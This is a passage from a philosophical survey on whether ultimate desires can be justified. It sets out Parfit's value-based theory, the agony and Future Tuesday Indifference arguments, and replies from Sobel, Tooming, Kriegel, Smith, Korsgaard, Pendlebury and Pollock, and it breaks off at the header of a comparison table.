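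Chang also disagrees with Smithies and Weiss about whether feelings of attraction are open to criticism. Smithies and Weiss think an ultimate desire, like a stick's looking bent, is neither rational nor irrational. Chang thinks it makes sense to ask what reason she has to want to turn a cartwheel, even if she has none. In her view, a desire can give someone a reason even if they have no reason for the desire, and it is still something they could have reasons to feel or not to feel.

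### Varying the example

Quinn's example leaves out so much that it can't show which omission matters. The radio man feels no attraction, expects no enjoyment, doesn't think turning on radios is good and achieves nothing worthwhile by it. Putting these features back one at a time helps to show which of them matters.

If turning on radios gave a man pleasure, he would seem to have a reason to do it. A Humean could say the reason came from his liking it, and a value-based theorist could say it came from the worth of pleasure. If instead he believed without any grounds that radios ought to be on, Smithies and Weiss would say that he had no reason to turn them on, since a groundless belief can't provide one. Suppose now that he felt attracted to turning on a radio but expected no pleasure and was sure there was nothing good about doing so. Chang would say that he had some reason to turn it on,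 while Raz would treat his attraction as an urge and say that he had none.

All these philosophers agree about Quinn's original case, which is a good reason to deny that a bare disposition can justify anything. They disagree about cases like the last one, and whether every desire needs support from the worth of what is wanted depends on those cases. A Humean can therefore accept Quinn's verdict and still hold that some desires give reasons without such support. But he has to give up the idea that a desire is only a disposition to change the world, and say what else it involves.

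## Reasons for wanting something for its own sake

Chang and Raz disagree about whether an attraction can give someone a reason to act when nothing else favours acting. Another question is whether people have reasons to want one thing rather than another. Derek Parfit thought they do, even when they want something for its own sake, and that these reasons are facts about the thing they want. If he was right, people don't have to take their ultimate desires as given.

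### The reason to act and the reason to want

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) defends a strong value-based theory of reasons against desire-based theories. He holds that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, and never from desires.

Both kinds of theory usually imply that people have some reason to get what they want, because most of what people want is in some way worth having. But they disagree about what the reason is. Suppose a woman wants her friend's suffering to end and could call a doctor. On a desire-based theory, she has a reason to call because she wants the suffering to end. Parfit would say that what the suffering is like for her friend is her reason both for wanting it to end and for calling. On his view, her desire is no part of this reason, and she would still have the reason if she didn't care about her friend at all.

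Parfit allows that some reasons depend on desires without coming from them. If a man can't work because he keeps thinking about ice cream, he has a reason to buy some. But the reason is that he could then work, not that he wants ice cream.

Parfit was inclined to think that the reasons to want a thing are the features that make it good, and that its goodness is not a further reason, though the name "value-based" may suggest that it is. A drug is good if it is safe and effective, and these features are the reasons to choose it. Its being good is only the fact that it has features like these, not a third reason. Similarly, if one ordeal would hurt more than another, the pain is the reason to prefer the other one. So Hume's exercising man could justify hating pain by saying what pain is like. Parfit points out that Hume ended the example by saying that something must be "desirable on its own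 account", although on Hume's theory he should have written "desired".

Parfit also argues that desire-based theories are "built on sand", because on them every reason gets its force from an ultimate desire that the person has no reason to have. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, thinks this may be the strongest argument against the idea that desires give reasons. If there is no reason to have a desire, he says, the desire is arbitrary, and it is hard to see why anyone should follow it. But Chang thinks her desire to turn a cartwheel gives her a reason even if she has no reason to want to turn one. She would say the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Parfit's examples are meant to show that some ultimate desires are better supported than others.

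### A demon who wants you to want mud

Suppose a demon will punish you unless you want a saucer of mud. You then have a strong reason to want the mud, but the threat doesn't show that there is anything good about having it.

Parfit's terms for this contrast are "object-given" and "state-given". An object-given reason for a desire is a fact about what the person wants, and a state-given reason is a fact about her wanting it. Either may concern what is good in itself or what has good effects. The woman with the suffering friend might have reasons of all four kinds:

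| | Good in itself | Good for its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | Her friend would no longer be suffering. | Her friend could enjoy life again. |
| State-given | It is good to feel sympathy for a friend. | Her sympathy would comfort her friend. |

Suppose a demon threatens to harm you unless you want some mud. The threat gives you a reason to want mud but no reason to get any, because the demon will spare you if you merely want it. So Parfit's claim that the reason to act on a desire is the reason to have it can hold only for object-given reasons, which come from features of the thing desired rather than from the benefits of having the desire.

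Parfit gives a similar example. If he knew he was going to be tortured tomorrow, he might be better off wanting to be tortured, since he could then look forward to it. It might be rational for him to give himself this desire, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. But he thinks the desire would still be irrational, because it is irrational to want torture for its own sake. Strictly, he says, the good effects of a desire are reasons to want to have it and to try to have it, not reasons for the desire itself.

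Philosophers often call considerations like the demon's threat reasons of the wrong kind. One way to recognise them, which Tooming mentions in *Desire's Own Reasons*, is that people can't easily respond to them directly. Someone who sees rain running down the window will believe that it is raining. If you offer her money to believe it on a dry day, she may agree that the belief would be profitable and still not believe it. Similarly, you could accept that wanting mud would save you from the demon and still not want mud.

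Desire-based theories can account for the demon case, since you want to avoid punishment, but they can't allow the reason in the top left-hand corner of the table. On these theories, any reason for a desire must come from some other desire. The woman may have a reason to want her friend's suffering to end because she wants her friend to enjoy life again. But if she wants the suffering to end for its own sake, no other desire supports hers, and having a desire is not a reason to have it.

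### Desires as apparent reasons

Hume might reply that a passion, like a headache, isn't the sort of thing anyone could have reasons for. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered an account on which people can have reasons for their desires. Copp and Sobel (2002) discuss this account in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*. Scanlon had once thought that the idea of a desire was clearer than the idea of a reason. He came to believe that this "got things almost exactly backward", and explained desire as partly a matter of taking something to be a reason.

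In Scanlon's "directed-attention" sense of desire, a person who wants something finds her attention drawn to considerations that seem to her to favour it. The agent in the bar might keep noticing how cold the lager looks, and the coldness would seem to be a reason to drink it. This impression can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can, though it isn't yet a belief. The agent's desire is therefore open to challenge, because the apparent reason for it may not be a real one.

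Scanlon also claimed that this belief-like element is what gives desires their power to move people. On his view, a rational person's judgement that she has a compelling reason to do something is enough to explain why she does it, without any further desire. Copp and Sobel reply that even Scanlon's account must assume the person's rationality, which includes a disposition to act on her judgements about reasons. This disposition works rather like a desire, since it leads her to change the world rather than her mind. They find it plausible that the disposition is usually a general condition of the person and not a desire, but they think Scanlon needs to say more about the difference.

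They also ask what he means by calling attitudes such as belief and intention "judgment-sensitive". If he means that a state is a belief partly because it *ought* to respond to judgements about evidence, then a claim about what someone believes is no longer purely empirical. If he means only that these states do respond to such judgements in a rational creature, he holds the fairly standard view that mental states are sets of dispositions. Copp and Sobel think this second view conflicts with what he says elsewhere about desire and motivation.

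These objections do little to weaken Parfit's theory. He needs to show that there are reasons for ultimate desires, and there could be such reasons even if a desire were only a disposition to act. Scanlon's account of desire would not be enough to establish Parfit's theory either, because a person can seem to see a reason where there is none. As Copp and Sobel note, someone could perhaps accept that account and still hold that desires are the only source of reasons.

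### The agony argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit presented an argument against desire-based theories that he called decisive. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the "Agony Argument" and takes it to be Parfit's favourite. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. On a desire-based theory, a person has a reason to avoid future agony only if avoiding it would serve a desire that she now has, or would now have if she knew the facts and deliberated well.
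2. Someone could know the facts, deliberate well and still have no such desire.
3. So a desire-based theory implies that this person has no reason to avoid future agony.
4. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

In the 2001 paper, Parfit gives the example of someone who chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain now. The difference between agony and mild pain is a strong reason not to make this choice. But this difference isn't a fact about the person's present desires, so on a desire-based theory it can't by itself be a reason.

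A Humean might deny the second premise on the grounds that nobody who vividly imagined agony could be indifferent to it. That may be true of human beings, but the argument requires only that such indifference is possible, and Humeans usually say that people could want anything for its own sake. If Humeans instead say that good deliberation would lead every possible person to want to avoid agony, whatever that person cared about before, they have accepted that reason can require an ultimate desire.

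A desire-based theorist might reject the fourth premise and say that a person who truly didn't care about future agony would have no reason to avoid it. Most people find this very hard to believe, and Sobel, who defends desire-based theories, accepts the premise. Richard Chappell finds the argument fairly persuasive but points out in *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) that it also counts against nihilists, who think that nobody has reasons for anything. He prefers a more modest argument that targets only the reasons desire-based theories imply people *do* have. In his example, a man is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If the man wants to do it, and deliberation wouldn't change his mind, a desire-based theory seems to imply that he has some reason to do it, which even a nihilist can deny.

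### The desires inside pleasure and pain

Sobel's reply concerns the first premise and builds on an argument about matters of taste. *Pain for Objectivists* (Sobel 2005) argues that neither Parfit nor Scanlon can explain people's reasons in such matters without appealing to desires. Suppose someone orders chocolate ice cream because she prefers it to vanilla. A value-based theorist won't want to say that chocolate is objectively the better flavour, but he can say that her reason is that she will enjoy it more. He then needs to explain what enjoyment is.

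Heathwood argues that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it. Another view is that enjoyment is a particular feeling, but Heathwood objects that basking in the sun and solving a Sudoku puzzle don't seem to have any one feeling in common. A better version of this view treats pleasantness as a quality that very different experiences can share, as very different sounds can all be loud. But the scratch of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to some people and doesn't bother others, and it would be odd to say that either group has misheard it. A perfume can also become sickening after an hour even if it smells the same.

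On this view, agony is presumably a sensation that the sufferer desperately wants to be rid of. So when Parfit says that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, Sobel can reply that its nature includes the sufferer's desire to be rid of it. Even someone who doesn't care today about tomorrow's agony will want it to stop when it comes.

Parfit also thought that likes and dislikes make experiences pleasant or painful. But he replied that on a desire-based theory only *present* desires count. He describes a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't care however well informed she was. If she gets lung cancer, her illness will frustrate many strong desires she will have then. Parfit says that anyone who treats these future desires as a reason for her to stop smoking now has switched to a value-based theory. Sobel finds this a questionable choice of terms. According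 to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he favours a "temporally-neutral" desire-based theory, on which a person's future desires can give her reasons now.

Heathwood thinks there is more at stake here than terminology. He finds that the main arguments for desire-based theories support only theories about present desires. Williams, for instance, argued that a reason must be able to explain what a person does. The smoker's future desires can't explain anything she does today if nothing could make her care about them today. Another argument is that desire-based theories make reasons less mysterious, because the pull of a reason is just the pull of a desire. But a desire the smoker will have in thirty years doesn't pull her now. Heathwood admits that his point doesn't affect anyone who holds a desire-based theory on other grounds.

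Sobel can therefore escape the agony argument if he has other grounds, but he also has to give up much of Hume's view. On a temporally neutral theory, the smoker has a reason to protect her health whatever she now wants. If she doesn't care about her health, her present desires could be criticized for leaving out something she has reason to care about.

Heathwood's second reply doesn't depend on time. Even if enjoyment contains a desire, he says, the reason comes from the whole state of having an experience while wanting to have it, not from the desire itself. He compares this with knowledge. Suppose that knowing things is good for people and gives them a reason to read the newspaper. People can know only what is true, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to make random statements true.

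This shows that a part of something good needn't be a source of reasons, but not that the desire does nothing to make enjoyment worth having. The taste of chocolate is worth nothing to someone who doesn't want it and becomes worth having as soon as she does, much as a desire-based theorist would expect. Parfit could avoid the difficulty by saying that pleasure and pain are just feelings, whether or not anyone cares about them. But then, as Heathwood points out, we can imagine a creature that cares as little about the feeling of pleasure as we do about the white of a page, and it is hard to see why this creature should seek the feeling out.

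Parfit's view of pain also commits him to taking some desires as given. He thinks that liking or disliking a present sensation is neither rational nor irrational, and he says the same of the urges involved in hunger and thirst. If the agent in the bar hates the feeling of a dry throat, it neither has nor needs a reason to. But it can have reasons for its attitudes to future experiences, such as wanting not to be thirsty all the way home.

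### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational preference is a man with what he calls Future Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future suffering in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Given the choice, he would take agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit's argument can be set out like this:

1. The man has no relevant false beliefs. He knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much and will be just as much his own, and that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar.
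2. The fact that an ordeal would be much more painful is a strong reason not to prefer it.
3. The fact that it would happen on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
4. So the man's preference is strongly contrary to reason, and since he knows all the relevant facts, it is irrational.

If the man's preference would survive deliberation, Williams and Hume have no grounds for objecting to it. The preference is also consistent, because he can rank painful days however he likes as long as he sticks to the ranking.

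A man who accepts agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain today is making a similar mistake, though Parfit thinks his preference is less irrational. Perhaps people have some reason to care less about what is further in the future, but a delay of one day couldn't make up for the difference between mild pain and agony. Other strange preferences may not be irrational at all. Someone might choose the more painful of two ordeals because he thinks he deserves it or wants to strengthen his will.

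Hubin could say that the man is mistaken about what is desirable but not irrational. Parfit disagrees because he thinks whether a desire is rational depends only on a person's *non-normative* beliefs. If you believe your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to want to jump into the canal, even if there is no fire. But the man can't excuse his preference by saying he believes pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter, because that is a belief about what he has reason to care about.

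The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). According to Chappell's "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street distinguishes two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. He cheerfully books an agonising operation for Tuesday, but when Tuesday arrives he is horrified and tries to cancel it. He is then in conflict with himself, almost as if another person took over his body once a week.

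In the other version, which Street uses to defend him, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street imagines someone called Indy, whose psychology follows a regular cycle, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He notices the sensation but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way. Street argues that once we picture him in this much detail, he is no longer obviously irrational.

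Chappell replies that Indy differs from the man in Parfit's example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that his pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He could be responding to a difference in how the pain feels rather than to the day of the week. Parfit's man cares about Tuesdays as such, and his pain feels the same every day.

Chappell offers a test of whether Indy is really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. A machine will give him either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will also convince him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and has merely been lucky to avoid it. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

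Chappell is right that Indy seems reasonable only because his Tuesdays don't hurt much. This helps Parfit, since it suggests that we judge the man's preference by how bad the pain will be for him. But Chappell's last step appeals to intuition, and a Humean could still say that the man who chooses Tuesday is merely very unlike the rest of us.

### Desires that satisfy the people who have them

Tooming looks for reasons that bear on a desire because of the kind of state it is, as evidence bears on a belief, without asking whether the desired object has worth. He thinks such a reason must be able to change people's desires directly, and that a person aware of it must be able to see that the desire is a fitting response to it.

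He argues that goodness doesn't provide reasons like these. People's desires don't reliably respond to what seems good in an absolute sense, and many good things have nothing to do with a given person's life. "Good for me" is closer, but he finds it too vague. Second-order desires don't help either, because we would then need a standard for assessing them. Parfit could accept much of this and deny that it matters, since he doesn't think a fact must be able to move someone in order to be a reason for her.

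Tooming's own standard relies on two senses of "satisfy". If someone wants an ice cream and gets it, her desire is satisfied, but *she* may be disappointed. He proposes that a desire is correct when satisfying it would also satisfy the person who has it, and that the reasons for the desire are whatever explains why she would be satisfied. If mushroom soup would satisfy you because it is warm and has dill in it, then the warmth and the dill are reasons to want it. Tooming doesn't equate this satisfaction with pleasure, because a person can be satisfied when she is merely relieved, and someone whose brain is stimulated to produce pleasure may not find it satisfying.

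To support this, Tooming points to how desires change. If something keeps disappointing us, we tend to want it less, and imagining it can have a similar effect. Psychologists have found that food cravings strengthen or weaken depending on how appealing people imagine the food to be. Other experiments suggest that people become more willing to help someone after vividly imagining doing so. These findings fit the idea that desires are sensitive to expected satisfaction, but they don't show that people *ought* to want what would satisfy them. Tooming also leaves aside the general objections to deriving reasons from the nature of a mental state.

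Tooming's standard improves on Brandt's test, which counted against the squeamish diner's appetite for tripe. If the diner would enjoy the tripe and feel satisfied afterwards, Tooming can say that nothing is wrong with wanting it. The standard also seems to count against the man who chooses agony on a Tuesday, provided that he suffers when it comes, but it may not if he is like Indy.

The standard has more trouble with desires about what happens after one's death. Tooming can explain a desire for future generations to do well, because a person would be satisfied if she were there to see it. But if she wants people to remember her when she is dead, she can't be there to see it, and Tooming accepts that she may have no reason of this kind for her desire. On Parfit's theory, she has a reason to want to be remembered if being remembered is worth something, even though she will be dead.

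Tooming also accepts that a desire can meet its own standard even when the person shouldn't have it. Someone who enjoys causing harm might have a correct desire to cause it, although he has much better moral reasons not to want to.

### Valuing what has no worth

The agent in the bar says it wants lager because it values happiness. Parfit would say the reason is how relief from thirst will feel, not the fact that the agent values happiness.

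Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model would let a designer give the man with Future Tuesday Indifference a value called Comfort and a rule that pain demotes Comfort on every day except Tuesday. If the man learned that his operation was due on Wednesday, he could derive a desire to move it to Tuesday, even if that meant having no anaesthetic. He could explain fully how this desire follows from the value, the rule and the circumstances, but on Parfit's theory that would not make it any less irrational.

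Conversely, if none of the smoker's values concerns her distant future, she may be unable to derive any desire to stop smoking from them. Parfit thinks she still has a strong reason to want to stop.

A person's values can also support having a desire in the way the demon's threat does. Someone who values being cultured might want to develop a taste for opera. Her value gives her a reason to try, but it doesn't show that listening to opera is good in any way. If she sits through a whole season without enjoying any of it, that counts against wanting to go again by Tooming's standard, however highly she values being cultured.

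Values can still be relevant on Parfit's view. A stamp collector who values rarity will be delighted to own a rare stamp, and her delight is worth having even if rarity isn't. But this gives her a reason to buy the stamp only if she really will be delighted.

Parfit's two cases both concern pain, the subject on which he is most likely to get everyone to agree. He says that value-based theorists disagree about what else is worth achieving. Some think we have most reason to want whatever would be best for everyone, others that we may give priority to ourselves and the people we love, and others that some things are worth doing out of respect or loyalty even when they benefit nobody. Someone who accepts everything Parfit says about agony still has to decide whether honour, rare stamps or posthumous fame are worth wanting.

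## Where the justification of a desire ends

The traveller in Liverpool wants to catch the 1.30 train because he wants to see his friend before the friend leaves for Australia, and he wants that because he values friendship. If someone asks why he values friendship, he can reply in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model only that it is one of his values. The questions seem to end at a value, whereas Hume's questions about exercise ended at a desire. A Humean can therefore object that deriving desires from values still leaves something to be taken as given, one step further back.

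Parfit would tell the traveller to point to whatever is worth having in a friendship. Other philosophers have tried to end the justification with something that relies less directly on worth. We can compare their proposals by asking whether anyone can criticise the thing the reasons end with, and whether two people could value different things without either having made a mistake.

### Innocent until found guilty

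The traveller might say that he needs no reason to value friendship as long as nothing counts against it. Kriegel works out a view of this kind. Internalists such as Williams hold that a reason to act requires some link to the person's motivations. Kriegel considers a stronger thesis, which he calls "hyper-internalism", that wanting to do something is enough to give a person some reason to do it, though other considerations can defeat that reason. He uses "desire" for any attitude that favours something and motivates a person to pursue it, so his thesis covers the traveller's attitude to friendship.

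Kriegel models his argument on Harman's view that beliefs start out justified. One advantage of this view is that we needn't prove there is an external world before we are justified in believing in one. Other theories require a belief to pass a test before it is justified, and Kriegel thinks moral philosophers have set similar tests for desires. Depending on the philosopher, a desire must be for something that reason can recognise as good, come from the right kind of emotion, or fit in with the person's other desires.

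His main argument is that we are surely justified in wanting not to commit genocide, but would not be if desires had to pass tests like these. He concludes that desires must start out justified. He finds this natural in small matters too, since someone who feels like scratching her ear seems to need no further reason to scratch it.

But if a desire gives a person some reason to act on it, so does a desire to commit genocide. Kriegel discusses Jean Kambanda, Rwanda's prime minister during the 1994 genocide, whose desire to incite the killing would have given him some reason to do so. Kriegel replies that other reasons outweighed this one so heavily that we can't tell by intuition whether it was negligible or absent. He also suggests that they might have cancelled it altogether. He takes this distinction between outweighing and cancelling from the philosopher John Pollock. If a wall looks red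 but a reliable witness says it is white, the witness gives you stronger evidence that it is white. If you learn that a red light is shining on the wall, its looking red is no longer evidence that it is red.

Cancellation is the better reply, but Kriegel then has to explain what cancels a desire's standing. We have a rough idea of what cancels a belief's standing, because the red light bears on whether the belief is true. Kriegel mentions desires that people form unreliably or irresponsibly, but it is hard to say what a reliable desire would be reliable about unless some things are worth wanting. If Kambanda's desire lost its standing because of what killing does to people, then the justification depends mostly on that fact about killing.

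Kriegel's thesis also gives the traveller less justification than he needs, because it is about desires that justify actions. Even if valuing friendship gives him a reason to catch the train, it may not follow that he has any reason to value friendship. A hermit who values solitude starts out in an equally good position. If neither encounters a good objection, they can go on valuing opposite things without either being at fault.

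### Fitting in with everything else one wants

Michael Smith once thought that people could do more to support their ultimate desires. In *Internal Reasons*, Smith (2009) ties what is desirable for an agent to what she would desire if she were fully rational. This resembles Williams's view, but Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that Smith includes more in deliberation. On Smith's account, a rational person also tries to make her desires systematically justifiable, much as a scientist looks for a theory that makes sense of many observations.

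Suppose the traveller wants to say goodbye to his friend, to hear how his sister's interview went and to sit with a neighbour who has been ill. A general desire to be close to people would make sense of all three. Smith thinks the traveller has reason to add this desire if it would make his desires more unified. He would then want closeness for its own sake, and he could defend this desire by pointing to how well it fits with the others. The same process could count against a desire. If he is determined to avoid one old schoolfriend and can't say how that person differs from the rest, he may have to reconsider.

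Hills objects that rational deliberation need not involve systematising one's desires. Someone may like old maps, cinnamon and the sound of rain, and it is hard to see how acquiring a general desire that covered all three would make her more rational. When one theory explains many observations, its unity is some evidence that it is true, but it isn't clear what unity among desires would be evidence of, unless desires can be right or wrong about what is worth wanting.

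Fitting in with the rest of a person's life may also be too weak a test of whether a desire is justified. Amit (2018), in *Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification*, points out that people sometimes keep up old friendships out of routine when they no longer value them. If the traveller's trips to London are like this, they may fit well with the rest of his life, but that hardly justifies them. Amit thinks that a person's *valued* ends justify one another, which excludes the routine visits. But Amit is explaining what makes an end valuable from the person's own viewpoint, and that viewpoint may be a terrible one.

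The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. All his other desires fit this one, and he makes no mistakes about the facts. By the standard of unity, he may do better than the traveller, whose love of friendship sometimes conflicts with his love of quiet evenings.

Smith hoped to exclude such cases. Hills reports that he held, against Williams, that reasons are not relative to the agent. He thought fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He could allow that a sociable man and a shy one should live differently, since temperament is part of a person's circumstances. But he couldn't allow that Caligula was fully rational if other fully rational people would want Caligula to stop. However, coherence alone doesn't guarantee that people who start with very different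 desires will converge.

In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says the answer he gave in his 1994 book, *The Moral Problem*, is wrong. He now looks to the nature of agency to explain how people can criticise ultimate desires. In papers from the 2010s, he had argued that an ideal agent is very good at learning about the world and at realising her desires. He thought such an agent would want to help people have and use these abilities, and not to interfere with them. This would rule out Caligula's desires. It only partly supports the traveller, because it gives him a reason to help people in general, and a stranger in Liverpool might need his help more than his friend does.

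### Whether desires can clash

Some recent work on rationality makes more modest use of coherence. People are structurally irrational when their attitudes don't fit together, whatever those attitudes are about. The philosopher Alex Worsnip notes that we can make this criticism without knowing anything about a person's circumstances or evidence. If someone believes both that it is Monday and that it isn't, we can tell that they are structurally irrational without checking a calendar.

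Desires don't clash in quite this way. The traveller can want both to go to London and to stay at home without being irrational. But it does seem irrational for him to want to see his friend, notice that the 1.30 train would get him there, and be completely indifferent to catching it. He could resolve this either by coming to want to catch the train or by ceasing to want to see his friend. The criticism therefore applies to the combination and doesn't settle which part should change.

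Suppose a woman wants money only because she thinks it will make her happy, and she hears of a well-paid job that would make her miserable. She isn't irrational if she doesn't want the job, even though it is an excellent way to get money. The best explanation is that the pressure to want a means comes from what she wants for its own sake, which is happiness. If so, we assess her other desires by her ultimate ones, and the requirement to want the means to our ends gives us no way to assess the ultimate desires themselves.

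Desires can also be assessed by whether they fit a person's beliefs about what is desirable. If Smith is right that a rational person wants what she believes to be desirable, someone who believes friendship is desirable but doesn't want it is structurally irrational. But a hermit who sees no reason for friendship and doesn't want it is coherent, and so is Caligula if he believes that other people's suffering is worth pursuing.

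### Working out what one values

Aristotle said that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai argued against this in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). Choosing a means usually requires giving up something else one wants, so a person weighing means is often weighing ends as well.

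David Wiggins gave a more sympathetic reading of Aristotle in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975–76), on which what contributes to an end can include what would count as achieving it. Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday begins with only a vague description. She has to work out what would fit that description and be possible for her before she can look for means. Van der Weide and colleagues' house-buyers similarly broke fun down into features such as centrality, but they already had their views about fun, while Wiggins was interested in how people arrive at such views.

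Henry Richardson developed the specification of ends into a general method in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person specifies an end by adding details, such as when, how and towards whom she will pursue it, so that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. This can resolve a conflict between ends without ranking one above the other.

Suppose the traveller begins by thinking that a good friend is there in person at important moments. But the train fare would use up money he has promised to lend to someone else, and he remembers that his friend hates farewells. He decides that being a good friend means keeping his promises and being there when his friends want him, so he telephones London and keeps the money for the loan. He has reasoned about friendship itself, and he can now better explain why he values it, by saying that he values having people who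 can rely on him.

Deliberation can also go beyond specifying his original end and lead him to abandon part of it. He may realise that much of what he called friendship was a fear of being left out, and stop accepting every invitation. Richardson allows such revisions and judges them by how well they make the person's ends cohere.

The traveller still needs a way to tell a good specification from a bad one. Coherence doesn't provide one, because Caligula can also use it to work out which torments would be most exquisite. Wiggins relied on the judgement of a wise person, who considers the largest number of concerns that really bear on a situation. This gives the traveller grounds for rejecting Caligula's specifications, but only if there is a fact about which concerns really matter.

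### Stepping back from a desire

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard describes someone who has a powerful impulse to act but "backs up" from it and asks whether to act on it. Once they reflect, the desire isn't enough, and they need a reason. Korsgaard thinks their search for reasons ends when they can endorse acting on the desire. What they can endorse depends on their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend. The traveller could say that if he ignored his friend's departure, he could no longer think of himself as a friend.

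G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso can value himself as a man of honour and endorse killing for the sake of his honour. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a real obligation in one sense. But she argued that if he kept reflecting, he would find that he must value humanity in himself and in others, and would have to give up his role. If she is right, people can differ without fault in their friends and professions, but not in whether they think other people matter.

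*The Kantian's Desire* (Pendlebury 2025) sets out and tries to answer a different objection to the image of backing up. If the traveller's wish to see his friend is only an impulse that he observes in himself, it is hard to see why it should bear on his decision any more than a twitch would. Matthew Boyle and other critics conclude that human desires can't be alien to reason in this way. They think desires already express practical reason and are something like judgements about what to do.

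Pendlebury thinks a desire can arise independently of reason and still matter in deliberation, because of what reason is like. He finds this view in Kant, who holds that every rational being with needs has its own happiness as an end. Happiness involves satisfying one's inclinations in an organised way, so that they fit together over a whole life. Pendlebury calls happiness a "big end with little ends in it". The traveller's wish to see his friend gives him a possible little end. He can ask whether it fits with his other ends and his future, and whether the moral law allows it. He may decide against seeing his friend, but he has a reason to consider it, because satisfying his inclinations in an organised way is already his end.

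Kant also explains why people have this end. Other animals have needs, but they act on instinct without thinking about their lives as a whole. A human being knows that she has a future and must provide for it. On Pendlebury's reading, having happiness as an end is just wanting things with this awareness. The traveller can step back from his wish to see his friend, but nobody can choose not to pursue happiness.

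Korsgaard can't simply adopt this answer, because she thinks an end we couldn't choose to give up would make us unfree. Pendlebury suggests she could instead describe the will as partly a capacity to get what is good for oneself in a way that is compatible with others getting what is good for them. But he doesn't find this view in her texts, where only efficacy and autonomy are essential to agency.

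Pendlebury explains how a desire can count in deciding what to do, which is less than justifying it. The traveller's wish to stay in bed counts on the same terms as his wish to see his friend. Kant's ethics gives friendship some further support, because it requires each of us to share other people's ends as far as possible. In Pendlebury's example, if you want to varnish a bookcase, I can help by fetching more varnish or another brush, but not by pushing you out of the room and finishing it myself. The traveller should therefore care about his friend's plans whatever he himself wants. But he should care about everyone else's plans too, so this doesn't explain what is special about a friend.

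Someone might also ask why we should live as beings with this kind of will. Pendlebury replies that the question assumes without argument that reasons exist independently of the will, which a Kantian denies. This reply is fair, but it gives Parfit, who holds that assumption, no reason to abandon it.

### Liking how things are

Finally, the traveller might say that he likes his life better when he has friends. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* gives feelings of this kind a central place in a theory of how people and artificial agents could work out their values. Pollock defines value as whatever an agent measures when it compares goals and plans, and he asks how the agent could compute it, not what has worth.

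Pollock first concludes that an agent can't start from a complete ranking of situations, because there are too many to store. He thinks at least 150 simple kinds of situation matter to people. If each can be present or absent, there are more than 10⁴⁵ combinations, while one estimate he cites puts human long-term memory at about a billion bits. An agent could instead store a number for each simple kind and add the numbers up, with separate entries for combinations that are exceptions. For example, vanilla ice cream is worth less straight after a dill pickle. If two stored combinations overlap, the agent subtracts the value of the shared part to avoid counting it twice.

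Pollock then asks where the stored numbers come from. He doubts that agents could get them by learning about objective goods, since he knows of no plausible account of how they would. A designer could not easily build them all in either, because an agent that values democracy needs the concept of democracy, and it could hardly have that concept without knowing a good deal about the world. So the agent must acquire many of its values as it learns.

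Hume would say that values come from desires, but Pollock thinks people can criticise their desires by what they turn out to like. Suppose a woman longs to travel abroad but hates the flights and the food when she goes. She may still sincerely say that she likes foreign travel, because she hasn't noticed that she never enjoys it. Pollock thinks that both her desire and her professed liking are mistaken. He also admits that he always enjoys skiing but that this doesn't make him want to go, which he calls irrational. The final test is how much a person likes her situation while she is in it, which Pollock calls "situation-liking". At first this feeling responds to things like hunger and pain, and through conditioning it comes to respond to beliefs as well.

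For Pollock, situation-liking is the rate at which value builds up, so the value of a course of events is the total over time:

value = ∫ situation-liking(t) dt

Suppose the traveller's liking falls by 1 during a two-hour journey and rises by 6 during an hour with his friend, so the journey contributes −2 and the visit +6. If there is a three-in-four chance that he will arrive in time, the trip has an expected value of 0.75 × 6 − 2 = 2.5 compared with staying at home. Pollock thinks people make similar calculations, using rough quantities instead of numbers. He compares this with drawing a shape whose area is about the average of three others, which people can do by eye.

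A feeling can still mislead if it depends on a false belief. Suppose the traveller enjoys his visits only because he doesn't know his friend laughs at him behind his back. Pollock would judge the value of the visits by how much the traveller would like them if he knew. For the same reason, a physicist who can't find a unified theory gains nothing by entering Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would make him believe he had found one.

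But suppose a pill would make the traveller as content alone as he now is with friends, and he would know exactly what it had done. He would have no false beliefs to correct, so Pollock's account seems to imply that taking the pill would be as good for him as keeping his friends. Many people would think he had lost something. Pollock could reply that he is only describing how people evaluate things. He is sympathetic to the further claim that situation-liking is the real source of value, but doesn't argue for it. Without that claim, the traveller has explained how he came to value friendship but hasn't shown that it is worth valuing.

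### Criticism and disagreement

| Where the reasons end | Can anyone criticise it? | Could faultless people still differ? |
|---|---|---|
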